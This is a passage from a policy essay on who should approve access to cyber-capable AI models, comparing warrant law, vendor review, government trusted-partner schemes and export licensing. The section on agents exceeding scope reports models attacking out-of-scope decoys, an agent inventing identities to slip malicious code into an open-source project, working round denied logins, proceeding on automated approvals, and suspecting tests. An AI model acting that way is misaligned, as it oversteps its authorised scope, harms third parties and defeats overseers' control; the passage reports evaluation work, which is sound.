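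The third option is a target allowlist, which names the addresses and systems the holder may test. The list alone doesn't show that their owners consented, because an attacker can list a victim's addresses. But it is more useful than a general promise, because an owner can confirm it, a reviewer can compare it with the record, and the service might enforce it. OpenAI's list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber doesn't replace a target allowlist, because a tester working from an approved address could still name any target.

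For a public website, an issuer could reasonably require a letter that it has confirmed with the owner, a code on the domain, and a list that matches both. For equipment inside a plant, it would have to rely on the letter and the list. Bug bounties are easier because the owner usually publishes the invitation and the rules, so the issuer can read them without asking anyone.

None of this helps much with exploit research. Anyone may download the Linux kernel and attack their own copy, so there is no owner to ask. But an exploit that works on the researcher's copy may also work on a stranger's server that runs the same version. Likewise, if Alder Security finds a way into the spare pump controllers, it has probably found a way into the same model at other utilities. A target list limits what the testers do during the fourteen days, but not what someone with a copy of the exploit does afterward.

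### Agents that exceed the scope

Even if all three testers keep to the grant, the model may not. Agents now do much of this work, running commands and reacting to the results over many steps without a person choosing each one. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, in July 2026 while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of testing in an exercise on imitation company networks that began the same month. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models.

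In Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace says that customers worried that testing their own companies could cause an incident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore worked on getting the model to follow instructions about what it should and shouldn't touch.

To measure this, OpenAI built a test called ExploitGym Honeypot, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the version used in September. ExploitGym is a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove it got in. OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and hid a second flag in the surrounding equipment, which the model had no permission to attack. One decoy was an internal software package registry with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an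 administrator. Breaking into a decoy takes about as much effort as solving one of the easier exercises, so a model is unlikely to do it by accident. A well-behaved model leaves the decoys alone however many times it fails at the real target.

At its highest reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never attacked them, and it captured the real flag in 1.3% of runs.

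In November OpenAI reported results for its specialised models. GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, against 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. When OpenAI added the safety instructions that it uses in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber's observed rate fell to zero. (OpenAI may have changed the set-up since September, so these figures don't show that GPT-5.6 Cyber was ten times better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol.)

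This is a large improvement, but the remaining risk depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a customer ran 1,000 independent jobs without the safety instructions, each as tempting as the test. The chance that GPT-6 Cyber would go out of bounds at least once is 1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 50%. With GPT-5.6 Cyber, the chance would be 94% after only 50 jobs. Most real jobs are probably much less tempting, since OpenAI picked exercises that the models could hardly solve honestly.

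GPT-6 Cyber's good score is also weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations, because the model may have practised something very like the test. By Johnson's account, its training included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises for Astra to match the honeypot test or reproduce that break-in. Models can also treat a situation as a possible test. Astra's written reasoning sometimes included the idea that a honeypot exercise might be impossible on purpose.

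An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, included in OpenAI's Astra system card, bears on how to word a grant. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where somebody seemed to have left the internet connection on by mistake. Astra sometimes used the connection to attack outsiders. In some runs it invented false identities, made honest contributions to an open-source project to win the developers' trust, and then tried to slip in malicious code. When the written scope didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the institute changed the scope to rule out the internet more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

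More explicit wording cut the violations about thirtyfold, which is a good argument for particularity. In a group of runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time but still often violated it. It also frequently considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how far that affected Astra's behaviour.

In OpenAI's study of its own coding agents, much of the misbehaviour came from eagerness to finish the task, combined with an assumption that anything not clearly prohibited was allowed. Under a search warrant, by contrast, anything not listed stays forbidden. The water utility's grant does forbid touching any unlisted system, but it would be wise to also name the ones an agent is likely to try, such as the suppliers' servers and the live control network. An error message may not stop the agent. In another of OpenAI's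 tests, when agents met barriers such as a denied login, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

Telling the agent to ask first helps only if a person answers. In the institute's experiment, Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases it had recognised that they were automated. An amendment to the grant should therefore come from a named person at the issuer, and the agent shouldn't be able to accept one on the testers' behalf. The testers also have reason to watch the agent closely, because OpenAI makes customers responsible for keeping their use within the approved scope, and that responsibility presumably covers what an agent does for them overnight.

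## Who approves a grant

Someone at the issuer must decide whether Alder Security gets fourteen days of access, and whether its testers may continue onto a supplier's server if an attack path leads there partway through. In the programmes of 2026, that person usually works for the company that sells the model. Warrant law would disqualify them, for reasons that also count against some of the government officials who might take over the job.

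### What a neutral judge adds

In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that "a neutral and detached magistrate" should weigh the evidence for a search, because the police are engaged in a "competitive enterprise". Even an honest officer who has spent weeks on a suspect will tend to find the evidence stronger than a stranger would.

Later cases show who isn't neutral. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the Supreme Court rejected a search warrant because the state attorney general had issued it while running the murder investigation himself. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), a justice of the peace had no salary and earned five dollars for each search warrant he issued but nothing for one he refused. The Court held that this invalidated the warrant, whether or not he had judged the evidence well. But an issuer doesn't have to be a judge, or even a lawyer. In *Shadwick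 v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Court let court clerks issue arrest warrants for breaches of city rules because they were independent of the police and able to assess the evidence. An issuer of AI capability grants could meet both conditions without being a court.

The officer also swears to the facts in the application. Lying under oath is a crime, and a court may throw out the evidence if the officer lied about something the warrant depended on. A false statement to an AI company breaks a contract and may amount to fraud, but the company can't prosecute anyone. A false statement to a US federal agency can be a crime even without an oath, which is one advantage of involving the government. However, the threat of prosecution won't deter a criminal in a country that doesn't extradite.

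The judge then looks for probable cause, which the Supreme Court has described as "a fair probability" that the evidence is in the place to be searched. This standard is hard to transfer to AI grants because the issuer has to predict what an applicant will do, rather than judge whether something is already in a house, and because nearly all applicants are honest. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 applicants, ten of them malicious, an issuer that knew nothing about an applicant could already be 99.9% sure they were honest, so a rule that approved anyone "probably honest" would approve everyone.

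A better standard would depend on the stakes. Let p be the chance that an applicant is malicious, B the benefit of approving an honest one and H the harm of approving a malicious one. On average, approval does more good than harm when (1 − p)B > pH, or equivalently when p < B/(B + H).

Suppose that misuse of a malware analysis tool does 100 times as much harm as an honest user does good. The limit is then about 1 in 100, and an unchecked applicant from this pool, at 1 in 1,000, is already under it. For a model that writes exploits, suppose the ratio is 10,000. The limit falls to about 1 in 10,000, so the same applicant is ten times too risky. The earlier check, with its 95% catch rate, would lower the risk among those it approves to about 1 in 19,000, which is low enough. These ratios are also invented, and nobody can measure H precisely, but an issuer could still say roughly how sure it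 needs to be at each tier.

American wiretap law adds a test of necessity. Under section 2518 of title 18 of the US Code, police must explain in their application whether other methods have failed, or why they would probably fail or be too dangerous. Police don't have to try every other method first, but the judge has to accept their explanation before approving the wiretap.

Anthropic applies a similar test only to Specialized Access. The test would be easy to use more widely, because applicants could attach requests that a public model had refused. Alder Security might show that the public model won't write an exploit for the pump controller, and that writing one by hand would take longer than fourteen days. The test would also stop issuers from granting strong access to people who merely find the safeguards annoying.

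### How often judges refuse

Judges approve nearly every wiretap that prosecutors ask for. In 2015, American courts reported 4,148 approvals and no refusals. The number of wiretaps fell to about 2,100 in 2023, but refusals are still rare. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret to approve the surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists, and critics call it a rubber stamp. From 1979 to 2012, it refused eleven of the government's nearly 34,000 applications.

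The court's defenders reply that weak applications never reach a final decision. The government normally sends a draft about a week ahead, and the court's lawyers ask questions about it. If the judge seems likely to refuse, the government amends the application or drops it. In 2013 Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told senators that 24.4% of the applications over three months had changed substantially because of the court's questions.

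Later figures support Walton. The federal courts now publish their own count, which includes applications the government dropped after learning the judge would refuse them. In 2018 the surveillance court dealt with 1,318 applications. It approved 985 as submitted, changed 261, refused 42 in part and refused 30 entirely. So it changed or refused about a quarter of the applications, although it refused only 2.3% entirely.

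The reply is much weaker for ordinary search warrants. Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley studied Utah's electronic warrant system, which records when a judge opens and decides each application. Judges approved 98% of applications, and 93% on the first submission, which means that few applications improved because a judge had sent them back. The median review took three minutes. Some applications were probably simple, such as a request for a blood test after a drink-driving arrest, but three minutes isn't long to read a sworn statement and think about it.

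Even careful questions won't reveal a fact that the applicant has left out. Independent surveillance court judges, who had only the FBI's version of the facts, approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, including the omission of information that made Page look less suspicious.

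An AI issuer would be in the same position if it only read applications. It needs staff who can call the water utility, check the testers' certificates and raise awkward questions that nobody else in the process has a reason to ask. It should also publish how many applications it approves, narrows and refuses, and how many are withdrawn, since outsiders can't tell a careful issuer from a careless one by the approval rate alone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish any of these numbers.

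### The vendor

The vendor knows more about the model than anyone else. Its staff have tested what the model can do, and they can see whether the applicant's account has a history of suspicious requests. They can compare an application with attacks they have found on other accounts. A judge or an official would have to ask the vendor for this information.

Vendors can also decide quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and on those for a service or product for clients in about one week, though Red Team reviews are taking longer than their two-week target. An applicant who requests a higher tier but already qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues.

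The objection to letting the vendor approve grants is essentially the one in *Connally v. Georgia*, where a justice of the peace was paid five dollars for each warrant he issued and nothing for those he refused. An AI company likewise earns money only from the customers it approves, and the sums are much larger. But it also has a lot to lose if an approved customer attacks a hospital. Which pressure is stronger depends largely on the value of the contract, which has little to do with how dangerous the applicant is. In doubtful cases, the company has a reason to refuse a freelancer, whose subscription is worth very little next to the risk of a scandal, and to approve a large bank, whose contract may be worth a great deal.

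Applicants also have little recourse. Anthropic's guide describes no appeal, only the chance to reapply, and the company keeps "sole discretion" over narrowing or withdrawing access for policy violations. It writes the policy, looks for violations and decides the penalty. Most businesses treat customers this way, but it matters more when customers have few alternatives, such as when only two or three companies sell a model that can do the work.

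A vendor could fix part of this while still deciding who gets a grant. It could keep sales staff away from applications, give refused applicants a general reason, and let them ask for a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first decision. These steps would catch simple mistakes, but they wouldn't make the vendor independent.

### The US government

In May 2026 the White House was considering a review system for powerful models. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the president had no clear legal authority to make one compulsory. The most likely basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government have its orders filled first and collect information about industrial capacity, but they doubted that it covered forcing a company to hand over a model. They proposed a voluntary two- or three-week test run by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards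 and Innovation. Companies would have good reason to agree, since they would want to avoid blame for an attack that a test might have prevented.

President Trump chose a voluntary system as well. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking abilities.
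- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else outside the company.
- The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model before the public does.

Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and the final order contains no criteria for choosing partners, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). Under another clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

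Trusted-partner status falls short of a warrant-style grant. The order provides for a named holder and a general aim, securing critical infrastructure, but it doesn't require anyone to write down tasks or targets. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a hospital chain left off the list couldn't use the order to challenge the decision, though it might have a claim under another law.

The government isn't obviously neutral, either. It doesn't sell models, but it uses them, and under the order it gets each covered model first. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer networks, so it has an interest in flaws that stay unfixed. An agency like that might hesitate to approve a researcher likely to find and publish a flaw it was using. The government may soon have a financial interest too. Quartz (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had confirmed continuing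 talks about the government taking a stake in the company. If that happened, the government would profit when OpenAI approved more customers.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

The first big case came within weeks, when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

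OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), dated 26 June, gives a milder account, saying that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But in a staff memo obtained by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government approved the participants, around 20 companies, and that OpenAI hadn't expected limits this severe. The memo is probably more accurate than the announcement, since Altman had less reason to be diplomatic with employees.

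The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman said the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director were involved in the approval. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, less than two weeks after the preview began. The process was quick for a model review but very crude as a way of approving customers, because cabinet members can't vet thousands of penetration testers. OpenAI publicly objected to making it permanent, arguing that it kept good tools from the people defending computer systems.

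Companies could in theory have refused to take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order has no penalty for staying out, but that companies that do so may lose ground in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. The Commerce Department had also used export controls that June to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, which would make AI companies more hesitant to refuse.

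On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). A new clearing house for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, would handle the approvals. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

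Under Anthropic's October rules, the US government takes part only in reviews for Specialized Access, the critical-infrastructure tier. This suggests a narrower government role than the sources predicted, at least for models already on sale. Involving officials in this tier makes sense because they know which systems a country can't do without, and there should be few applicants. But Anthropic doesn't say which agency takes part, what it checks or whether it can veto an applicant. If the agency can only advise, Anthropic still decides alone who gets a grant.

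### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they met the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House then declined to disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials went through it with companies at a meeting on 4 August. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, only participating companies would get the details, and the order doesn't require publication.

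Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that it covers only closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Various officials carry out the review, and no single office is in charge. During the 30 days, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model. It is unclear who the trusted partners are, or whether they can include foreign governments.

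So an applicant wouldn't know what to prove and would have trouble finding out whom to ask. There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to fail them. The case for keeping the partner criteria secret seems much weaker, since Anthropic publishes its evidence list and still refuses some applicants.

Critics with quite different politics objected. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wanted a civilian agency to do the job in public. Small developers worried that customers would come to prefer government-approved models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from left and right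 was asking the White House to publish the framework.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House doesn't appear to have released it since. That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described uncertainty among companies that wanted to become trusted partners. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that there were still no public criteria for partners to meet.

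### An independent panel

The Federation, a research organisation that works on science policy, objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres' contracts restrict their work for others, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

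This would be a large improvement on secret criteria, but government agencies would still make the final decision. The research centres depend on government funding, so they would be independent of AI companies but much less independent of the Defense Department. The proposal mainly covers how to judge models. A water utility could use it to find out whether it was eligible, but the process would not assess what the utility's testers planned to do.

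A panel of three could decide each grant, perhaps a penetration tester, someone who runs critical infrastructure and a lawyer. Committees at research institutions already review some pathogen experiments in a similar way. Under *Connally*'s rule for paying members, the applicant would pay the same fee whether the panel approved or refused the grant. Members would also have to stand aside when the applicant was a competitor or a client, which could happen often because the field is small and experienced testers tend to know each other.

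Speed would be the main difficulty. A panel that met once a month would be too slow for a fourteen-day test. The panel could vet each firm once and hear disputed cases, while a duty officer approved individual jobs, much like a judge who takes warrant applications at night. The officer should spend more than three minutes on each application.

### An industry body

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body for AI. The closest working model for approving users is probably the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbroking firms must join and fund. It writes rules, examines firms and punishes those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. When FINRA refuses a firm membership, it must explain why, and the firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the commission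 and then to a federal court.

A shared body could check each testing firm once on behalf of all AI companies. An impostor whom Anthropic had caught couldn't then try OpenAI, and an honest firm would fill in only one set of forms. The body could also hire better investigators than any one company would.

But the body's members would all still profit from approvals, even if they competed less to be the most lenient. The largest companies would probably write the rules. The arrangement might also break competition law, because rivals would be agreeing on whom to refuse. Ball and Frazier mention that the Defense Production Act allows certain voluntary agreements that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, so there may be a way around this, though they don't discuss a body of this kind. A supervisor like the commission would matter a lot, because without one, vendors would in effect be approving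 their own customers.

### Two keys

Under two-key approval, the vendor and an outsider must both agree. Federal wiretap law is similar. Before prosecutors can ask a judge for an ordinary wiretap of phone calls, a senior Justice Department official must authorize the application. The department can reject a weak application itself, and a judge from outside the department reviews the ones it approves.

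Suppose each key has the same error rates as the earlier check and makes its mistakes independently of the other. A malicious applicant then gets past both with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. With ten such applicants, the chance that at least one gets in falls from about 40% to about 2.5%, but the number of honest applicants refused rises from about 500 to about 974 of 9,990.

If the vendor and the outside approver read the same documents, their mistakes won't be independent. A good forgery that fools the vendor will probably fool the outsider too, while honest applicants still have to wait for both. So the two should check different things. The vendor could decide whether the applicant is genuine and which model the work needs, and the outsider could contact the target's owner and judge the purpose. If they worked at the same time, the applicant would wait only for the slower one.

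The standard of proof, the reasons for refusal and the route of appeal would have to vary with the issuer, roughly as follows.

| Issuer | Standard of proof | Reasons for a refusal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A published evidence list that gets stricter as possible harm rises | The general ground, without details of fraud checks | A second reviewer, then an outside arbitrator |
| Government | Public criteria, applied to sworn facts | Written reasons, with secret parts open to a lawyer who has security clearance | A court |
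| Independent panel | Findings on identity, authority over the target and need | A written decision, published with names removed | Different panel members |
| Industry body | One rulebook for all vendors | The rule that the applicant failed to meet | An appeals board, then a public regulator |
| Two keys | A separate test for each key | Which key refused, and why | The body that reviews that key's decisions |

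The government needs the most formal process because a company can't switch to another government. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares the trusted-partner scheme with drug approvals and environmental permits, where officials work from published criteria or leave records that a court can examine. The scheme has no public equivalent of either.

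For most defensive work, approval by the vendor alone is probably enough, because one bad approval can do only limited harm and a decision within two days is useful. For exploit writing and tests of critical systems, it makes more sense to require approval from both the vendor and an outside office. Anthropic's Specialized Access could become the first real example of this if the company named the agency involved and gave it a veto. It would still need an appeals process, and the outside approver would have to be an office that doesn't want the unfixed flaws for its own use.

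## Export licensing applied to AI models

The US government already runs a large export licensing system to decide who may have dual-use goods and what they may do with them. For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department applied this system to two of Anthropic's models. Officials rather than Anthropic decided who could use the models, and the department had to improvise much of the process.

### How an export licence works

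Corrosion-resistant reaction vessels can be used to make medicines or nerve agents, so they are on the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology. Whether an American firm needs a licence to export them depends on the specific item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Most American exports don't need a licence.

The firm applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Part 750* of the Export Administration Regulations sets out the review process. BIS considers the item, its end use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence about them. It must act on the application within nine days, usually by deciding it or sending it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to reply. A department that wants a refusal must give reasons and cite the law behind them, and one that misses the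 deadline is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through a series of committees and can reach the president.

The whole licence review has a limit of 90 days, but several kinds of delay don't count towards it. One is the time taken by a pre-licence check, in which officials verify the buyer's identity and the claims in the application.

The licence covers only the items, end uses and parties that the firm described. BIS can add conditions, which the firm must pass on in writing to whoever has to follow them. The firm can't transfer the licence without BIS's written approval, and if it lied in the application, the licence is void from its first day. Licences usually last four years, although an emergency licence expires by the end of the calendar month after the one in which BIS issues it. The firm must keep records. BIS can suspend or revoke any licence without notice.

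A refused exporter is told much more about the decision than a refused penetration tester. BIS has to give the legal basis, the specific reasons (as far as national security allows), any changes that might make the application approvable, and the name of an official who can discuss it. The exporter then has 20 days to respond before the refusal takes effect, and can appeal afterwards.

Export licensing is weak at checking goods after they ship. Officials can visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be, which BIS calls a post-shipment verification. But the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (2026) reported in June that these visits cover less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. Also, unlike a licence for reaction vessels, a licence for software or technology doesn't cap number or value, so a licence for an AI model could name the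 user and the purpose and still allow unlimited use.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign citizen with a green card doesn't count as a foreign person. Technology means information, such as drawings or process instructions. If the vessel maker shows controlled drawings to an Indian engineer who works in Ohio on a temporary visa, it has exported them to India. The rule on releases, which CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15* reproduces, covers conversations and visual inspections that reveal the technology or source code.

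### The June letters

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. It belonged to the same class as the company's restricted Mythos models but was open to the public, with strong safeguards against cyber misuse. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter required a licence before any foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

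Officials call this an "is-informed" letter. It tells one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not mention.

The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports the administration's account, in which Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which described the bypass as narrow and said the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play the problem down, but the government doesn't appear to have published anything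 that would let an outsider judge how serious the bypass was.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening. The Next Web (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. Payment cards and driving licences don't show citizenship, and a Texas firm's business account may include Canadian employees. More than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban was interfering with defensive work.

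On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. Commerce had evaluated the risk of diversion and was satisfied with the safeguards, so Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in the letter's Annex A. According to Anthropic, these were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so nobody had to separate staff by nationality. Ordinary technology licences cover a company's permanent foreign employees in much the same way.

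Fable 5 stayed under the restriction, although it was the model with the extra safeguards. This makes some sense if the government cared mainly about who was using a model. It knew who the Annex A organisations were but couldn't know who would use a model open to the public.

Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Fable 5 began to return on 1 July.

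### Whether Commerce had the power

Commerce cited two legal grounds on 12 June. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Congress let Commerce impose such a control by notifying a single company. But the section applies only to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Mayer Brown's account of the letter doesn't mention such a process.

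The second ground was section 744.22 of the regulations. It lets BIS require a licence, by notifying a company, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so for most users the licence requirement was close to a ban.

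Mayer Brown thinks the government had a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do. But the order was too broad. A nurse in Toronto is unlikely to work for Russian military intelligence, yet she needed a licence just as a Russian officer did. Commerce could fairly answer that the officer might use an account in Toronto, but he might also use one in Chicago under an American's name, and the order left Americans free to use both models.

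Both grounds also depend on two assumptions about AI models. One is that export law covers models. Commerce had previously tried to control model weights, the parameters that someone could copy and run elsewhere, but according to Mayer Brown it had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter didn't identify the item. Commerce could have pointed to "intrusion software", since the control list already includes some technology for developing it, but it would still have had to explain why a general-purpose model counts as that technology.

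The other assumption, that letting someone use a model is an export, is harder to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that people who use software on a remote server haven't received an export, so long as no technology or source code is transferred to them. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote its analysis. A Fable customer never receives the model. An answer might contain controlled information, but then only that answer would be an export. The June letter restricted every use, including ordinary ones such as getting help with a cover letter.

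Congress was already considering a bill to fill this gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would let the government control remote access to an item whose use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it.

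Supporters of the bill made Commerce's position more awkward. On 25 June, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants tougher export controls, argued that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access to advanced chips. Thirteen days earlier, BIS had required one for remote access to AI models. A pending bill doesn't prove that an agency lacks a power, since legislators sometimes spell out one it already has. The Senate sponsors were also more cautious. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) describes the 2018 law as not "explicitly" covering remote access. But BIS had told companies three times that this kind of use wasn't an export, and Commerce probably had the weaker side of the argument.

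No court has decided whether the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech argued that it did in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. Congress exempted decisions under the act from the general statute used to challenge federal agencies, so Legion's best option was probably to claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

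Legion dropped the case once access returned. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes the lawyer Diana Shutzer's objection that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Shutzer was speaking for a client, but the complaint about process is hard to dismiss. Commerce could send the same kind of letter again, and if it lifted the order within three weeks, as it did before, a judge might never rule on it.

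Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. Because the rule restricts the supply of physical chips, BIS didn't have to treat remote use as an export in itself. The rule also deleted the control list's January 2025 entry for AI model weights, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Export officials therefore have a clearer rule for the chips that run a model, but still have no published rule on who may use the model.

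### Annex A as a grant

The 12 June letter was a prohibition, and the grant came two weeks later with Annex A. The grant's known terms fall well short of those of an ordinary export licence, which already has most of the features of a warrant-style grant.

| Feature | Ordinary export licence | Annex A exemption for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent approver | Partly; several departments can object, but all belong to the executive branch | No; the commerce secretary controlled the list |
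| Stated justification | Yes; the applicant describes the end use | None reported for individual organisations |
| Specific scope | Named items, end uses and parties | One model and named organisations; no tasks or targets reported |
| End date | Usually four years | None reported |
| Record of use | The exporter keeps records, but officials inspect few shipments | None reported as a condition |
| Revocation | At any time, without notice | At any time |

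The most important gap is the lack of an independent approver. At a congressional hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed that the original order had gone through no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). He said that is-informed letters don't require one, although Defense, Energy and State would normally review a licence application. Kessler also said the order rested on a risk assessment and "wasn't based on a phone call", and he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that does such assessments. The center, like BIS, is part of Commerce, so one department assessed the risk, imposed the restriction, controlled the exemptions and decided when to lift it, a conflict of roles similar to the attorney general's in *Coolidge*.

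Lutnick also reserved the right to change Annex A "at any time", so an organisation on the list could have lost access to the model partway through a security test. BIS can revoke an ordinary licence just as suddenly, but an ordinary licensee knows which end uses the agency approved. An Annex A organisation may have had no way to tell whether it was complying, because the terms that became public didn't describe any permitted use.

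Even a properly issued export licence serves a different purpose from the one a warrant-style grant is meant to serve. Suppose Alder Security had wanted to use Mythos 5 in mid-June for its test of the water utility, and one of its three testers, Lindqvist, was a Swedish citizen on a temporary visa. The order would have required a licence for Lindqvist but not for the other two, whether or not the utility had agreed to the test. An American extortionist would not have needed a licence either. Export law exists to keep dangerous things from foreign adversaries, and it does little about domestic criminals.

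The ordinary 90-day review is also far too long for a fourteen-day test, though an emergency licence might work. Individual licences could never have worked for Fable 5, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, because BIS handles only tens of thousands of applications a year.

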